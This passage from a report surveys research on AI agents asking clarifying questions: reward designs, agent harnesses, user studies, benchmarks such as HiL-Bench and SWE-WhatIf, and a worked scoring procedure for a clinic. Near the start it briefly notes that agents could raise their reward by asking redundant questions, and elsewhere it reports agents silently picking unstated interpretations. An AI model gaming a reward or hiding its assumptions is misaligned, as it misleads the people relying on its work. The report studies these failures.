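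The reward was the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that failed one check scored zero on all the later checks. The redundancy check has to come first because a question about something the user has already said is always answerable, and asking it would otherwise be an easy way to raise the reward.

CLARITI's questions led to success on 36.8% of 250 shortened reports, and GPT-5's on 35.6%. The difference is only three reports, so the gain is that CLARITI used fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1. About the same share of each model's questions was answerable, but 26.4% of CLARITI's were about the error, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

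Removing either of the later checks lowered the success rate, to 32.0% without the check on importance and to 24.4% without the check on answerability, barely above the 22.4% with no questions at all. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by cluttering what the coding agent reads. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, asked questions that were no more answerable than those CLARITI asked without the answerability check, and the success rate with them was still 29.6%.

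All the reports in this test had something missing, so the test doesn't show whether CLARITI would avoid asking questions when a request is complete. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes a related reward for agents that use tools such as booking services. The reward is based on how much a question reduces uncertainty about the user's goal.

### Rewarding success, questions and fit together

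Sun and colleagues combined three rewards. The first was for completing the task. The second added 0.05 if every question was easy to answer, and subtracted 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would make the user do research. The third was for following the user's preferences about how to communicate, such as asking questions only at the start.

They trained Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, to find which parts of a program needed changing. These are its scores out of 100 on vague requests. A session counted as low effort if every question was easy, but not if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking.

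| Training | Task score | Low effort for the user | Fit to preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Reward for success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

The extra rewards did not improve the task score, but they made the agent much easier to work with. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers measured the same things they had rewarded. However, the agent also did better on eight preferences that did not appear in its training.

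The model also learned when to ask. After training, it asked about every vague request, up from half, and still seldom asked about precise ones. When it also had to make the repair, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests and fell from 56% to about 53% on precise ones.

### Separating the search for gaps from the work

A developer can also change the harness without changing the model. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used separate agents to look for missing information and to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the share of underspecified software problems solved from 61.2% to 69.4%. The system asked few questions on simple problems and more on complex ones.

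The study by Liu and colleagues suggests why this might help, though nobody has tested the connection. An agent in the middle of a job has many cues about what to do next, while one that only looks for gaps has fewer reasons to carry on.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. Its own method collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones in tests on four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

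The manager can try something similar without special software by asking one session only for a list of what the request leaves open, answering each item, and then giving the request and the answers to a new session.

### What happened with real people

Only two of these remedies have results from real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who worked with the CollabLLM version were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the untrained model, and took 10.4% less time. They took 15.6% less time than people whose assistant had only been instructed to ask questions, and that assistant often asked needless ones.

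The participants rated their own documents, and everyone had to continue the conversation for at least eight turns. This design favors an assistant that is good at conversation, and it can't show what people would choose if they wanted one quick answer. Even so, one participant complained that the CollabLLM version asked for information they had already given.

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience to repair software with one of three agents: a trained model, the same model before training, or GPT-5. On average, people rated the trained model 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of cases, they thought the trained model asked about the right number of questions. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training and 85% for GPT-5. People therefore probably liked it for how it worked with them.

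In simulation, the trained model almost never asked questions that would take the user much effort to answer. With real people, it asked more of these than the other two agents did, and some participants complained of generic questions and of an agent that went in circles when they didn't have the details. The simulated user had a complete description of the task to answer from, while a clinic manager might have to ask the receptionist.

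## Testing whether an AI can take part

A clinic choosing between two AI systems can't rely on published scores, because how often a system asks questions depends on its harness as well as its model, and most tests use tasks unlike the clinic's. But the clinic can run a small test of its own.

### A procedure for testing a system

1. Collect real requests in the words people first used, both clear and unclear. If there are too few, shorten some complete ones, but make sure they still sound natural. Wen and colleagues checked this by asking a model to tell software-shortened queries from people's own first attempts. It was right only 54% to 58% of the time.
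2. Pair each request with a complete version, as in *AM-Bench* and Wen and colleagues' study. After a job is finished, the clinic can write down everything the person turned out to want. If the system fails even with the complete version, its failure on the original says little about whether it should have asked.
3. Mark which gaps matter. The manager can ask whether a different answer would have changed the work. Researchers can check by running agents, as Pu and colleagues did.
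4. Decide who answers the system's questions. With nobody answering, the test favors systems that guess. A script treats every system alike but may not recognize a sensible question, and a person is realistic but slow.
5. Run each request several times. Suppose one system succeeds once in three runs on every request, and another succeeds every time on a third of the requests and never on the rest. As Huang and colleagues point out, both have the same average. But the manager could learn which jobs to trust to the second system.
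6. Score the result, the questions and the person's effort separately. Otherwise a lucky guess looks like good judgment, and a good result may hide an hour of corrections.

The system also needs the files it would have at work, because some gaps appear only after work starts. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes three to five gaps in each of 300 database and software tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with only the task description.

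### A worked score sheet

Suppose the clinic tests a system on 100 requests, 40 of which have a gap that matters. The system asks a question on 30 requests, and 24 of those questions are about a gap that matters.

| | Gap that matters | No gap that matters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Did not ask | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The system asked 30 questions, 24 of which (80%) were needed. There were 40 needed questions in total, so it asked 60% of them and missed 16.

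Next, the clinic reads the work on those 16 requests. Suppose the system stated its assumption on 5 and chose an interpretation without saying so on the other 11. An assumption should count as stated only if it is specific enough to reject, such as "I counted late cancellations as missed." The clinic should also record which guesses were right, since the system might not guess correctly again.

The asking rate alone would hide most of this. Here are four systems on the same 100 requests:

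| System | Requests it asked about | Needed questions asked | Questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 30 | 60% | 80% |
| One that asks about the wrong things | 30 | 15% | 20% |
| One that always asks | 100 | 100% | 40% |
| One that never asks | 0 | 0% | – |

The first two systems asked questions at the same rate, but the second asked only 6 of the 40 needed questions. In the table, the system that always asks is assumed to find the gap whenever there is one.

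Trinh and colleagues combine the two percentages into a score called Ask-F1, a harmonic mean, which is low if either percentage is low. The first system scores 69%. The system that always asks still scores 57%, which seems generous. Trinh and colleagues avoid such generous scores by counting every question separately, so an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. But Ask-F1 ignores how serious each mistake is. If a question takes 3 minutes, the six needless ones waste 18 minutes, which might be less than the time needed to redo work after one badly wrong guess.

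Forty gaps are also too few for a precise result. The system scored 24 out of 40, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so this result isn't enough reason for the clinic to choose it over one that scored 55%. Adding new requests would help more than rerunning the same ones.

The two percentages also help show what a system does badly. These are Trinh and colleagues' results on the database tasks. A model passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded, and an attempt could succeed only if the model resolved every gap.

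| Model | Passed with complete information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The two GPT models' questions were good but too few. Gemini found nearly as many gaps as Claude, but about two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. On the software tasks, only 26.3% of Claude's questions were about a gap. A clinic should therefore test a system on the kind of work the clinic does. Newer models have since replaced all four.

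### Why simulated users make tests too easy

Most tests have an AI model play the person. The model has the full answer, replies patiently and tends to reveal too much. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. All played customers talking to the same agent, across 165 airline and shop customer-service tasks.

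The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, and with the easiest model it succeeded in 77.8%. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person just asks for help with a return. If the simulated customer volunteers the order number, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked for it.

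The people in this study were also playing roles from written instructions. Real customers might be even harder to work with, because they have to work out what they want.

The choice of simulated user also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A clinic that compares two systems using different simulated users could mistake the effect of the simulated user for a difference between the systems.

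Simulated users can make an agent look either worse or better than it does with people. Seshadri and colleagues gave people in the United States a smaller set of tasks, chosen to range from easy to hard. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The researchers had sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each, so the agent had probably failed all five runs of some tasks by chance.

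The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and tests with simulated users predicted its results less accurately for the African American Vernacular English speakers. A clinic should therefore include requests from staff who write in different ways in its tests.

Automatic checks of the result have problems too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. They also judged 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. People aren't always right, since a customer may not know that the agent changed the wrong record. The clinic should both check the records and ask the person.

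Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user more realistic by telling it to behave more like the people they had studied. Some of its behaviors improved, but it became less realistic overall. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The clinic could have the manager answer questions on 20 of the 100 requests.

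### Replaying sessions with real users

Recorded sessions show what real users said, but a tester can't simply send the same messages to a new agent. If a developer scolded the old agent for saving a change too early, that message would make no sense to an agent that waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) introduces a simulated user that adapts to what the new agent does.

AI agents first turn the recording into a model of what the user wanted. The model lists the user's aims, what counts as meeting each one, and when the user would raise or drop it. In one session, a developer wanted a command to print its help text, and wanted the change kept on a separate branch and reviewed. The developer asked for a hint to be added after the review suggested one, so in a replay the simulated user asks for the hint only if a review suggests it.

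After each of the new agent's turns, the simulated user:

1. judges which criteria the agent has met and which conditions now apply;
2. updates the list of aims, and gives up on any where the agent has stopped making progress;
3. chooses what to ask for next and words it in the recorded user's style.

Kim and colleagues tested this in three ways on 89 real sessions. In one, they checked replication by comparing the simulated replies with what the user had actually said at the same point. In another, they checked robustness by repeating the comparison after paraphrasing the sessions and merging some messages. A language model scored the similarity from 0 to 100.

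For adaptation, they replayed each session with two versions of an agent. They told one to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. With a realistic simulated user, the second version should do better. Its score was

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1),

where both counts leave out the opening request. An agent therefore gains by meeting more goals or by needing fewer messages.

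| Simulated user | Similarity on original sessions | Similarity on rewritten sessions | Win rate of the agent that avoided objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |
| Script of the user's messages (SWE-Together) | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| Terse colleague (SWE-Interact) | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| Plain list of aims and criteria | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |

A win rate of 50% would mean that the simulated user did not distinguish between the two agents. Only SWE-WhatIf's rate, 66.3%, was significantly higher. That figure is not the share of its replies that were realistic. In 52% of the replays that Kim and colleagues checked, SWE-WhatIf asked at least once for work the real user had never requested. The better agent should win, but nobody knows how often it would have won with the real users.

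The scoring formula also shows why the clinic should keep the result and the effort separate, since it can give the same score to results a manager would not consider equal. If the real user sent 8 messages, an agent that meets 90% of the goals with 8 messages scores 0.9, and so does one that meets only 60% with 5.

Kim and colleagues then replayed 58 sessions with five models. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, but the ranking depended on how the user worked. GPT-6 Sol came first when the opening request was detailed and third when it was brief. It also came first in the 35 sessions where no aims depended on what happened during the work, and fourth in the other 23. A model that suits someone who writes long instructions may not suit someone who works things out along the way, though these groups are small and each model had only one attempt per session.

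Finally, 16 users of coding agents watched replays of their own sessions. Each person predicted how three named agents would rank, read up to three turns from each without knowing which was which, and then ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and 10 changed their first choice. Twelve said they had learned that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. Participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% did not.

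People's predictions of how they would rank the agents were no better than chance. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the predictions were unrelated to the later rankings, about 13 of 16 people would change their ranking, close to the 14 who did, and about 11 would change their first choice. Perhaps people don't know which agent suits them, or three turns are too few to tell. Nobody checked whether the participants' new choices served them better.

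SWE-WhatIf also assumes that the user accepted everything they didn't object to, including wrong assumptions they never noticed, which is a limitation for studying silent commitments. The simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for, so a new agent can't lead it to a new idea.

### How much the person's effort adds

A single score at the end also doesn't show whether working with the system was worth the person's time. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes plotting the value of the work against the person's effort, an approach called collaborative effort scaling. With a good collaborator, the value keeps rising as the person contributes more, and the person doesn't give up before seeing the benefit.

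They motivate the idea with five case studies, which they first published in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025):

- In data analysis, an agent delivers a full report with hundreds of lines of code, and wrong assumptions in it go unnoticed.
- A tourist gets a detailed plan for Rome without reasons for the choices, asks follow-up questions that the agent handles badly, and gives up.
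- A client realizes that they misjudged their tolerance for financial risk, but the agent can't reconcile the correction with its earlier advice.
- A student finishes the homework without understanding it.
- A mathematics professor gets one useful idea from an agent, but spends so long checking flawed proofs that working alone would have been faster.

In each case, the agent does roughly what the person asked but treats the first request as a complete description of what they need. Apart from the professor's account, these are mostly illustrative scenarios, so they are more useful for understanding the problem than for judging how common it is.

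Shen and colleagues also tested agents on travel planning with a simulated user. Further work after the first draft raised the score by at most 0.054 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the plans stopped improving after about five rounds. GPT-4o scored slightly lower with the user's help (0.479) than alone (0.518). All the models tested are now old.

Two versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 both reached about 0.68 at their best, but their curves differed. One version took an extra planning step to decide whether to consult the user. It would lose 35% of its final score if the user quit when progress stalled, compared with 21% for the other version.

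Real people may get more out of working with an agent. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), which introduced the environment for these simulations, also reports 150 sessions in which 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent. Their joint work beat that of an agent working alone in 66% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the kind of task. The solo agent had only the person's opening query, so some of the advantage probably came from what people added later.

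The clinic can draw its own curve by recording the quality of the work and the manager's time after each exchange. Suppose one system classifies 80% of appointments correctly after 5 minutes of the manager's time and 82% after 20, while another goes from 60% to 95% over the same period. The first is better for a quick estimate, and the second is better for a count that will decide the clinic's spending. Minutes are a better measure than the number of exchanges because reading a ten-page plan takes more effort than answering "yes" to a question.

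### What current tests leave out

Tests with an answer key can't easily include people who do not know what they want. Trinh and colleagues accept a gap only if it has one clear answer, which makes scoring fair but excludes a manager who hasn't decided whether late arrivals count. The clinic could include a few undecided requests and judge whether the system helped the manager decide, perhaps by giving a rough count under each definition.

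*HiL-Bench*, *AM-Bench* and SWE-WhatIf also don't include several people who disagree. In *HiL-Bench*, 22% of the gaps are contradictions, but the scripted user always knows which side is right. If the doctor wants fewer idle hours and the nurse wants fewer untreated patients, there is no right side. A simple test would give the system notes from both and check whether it points out the conflict or follows one of them without mentioning it.

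Tests of projects lasting weeks are rarer still. *AM-Bench* stops each run after five minutes, and the median session in Kim and colleagues' test had six messages from the user. *Kolab* (2026) describes professionals who work out requirements, revise decisions and move between several agents and tools, and notes that researchers have done little to test collaboration over such long workflows. To test this, the clinic could start a project with the system, change one decision in the second week, and in the fourth week ask the system which definition of "missed" it is using and who agreed to it.
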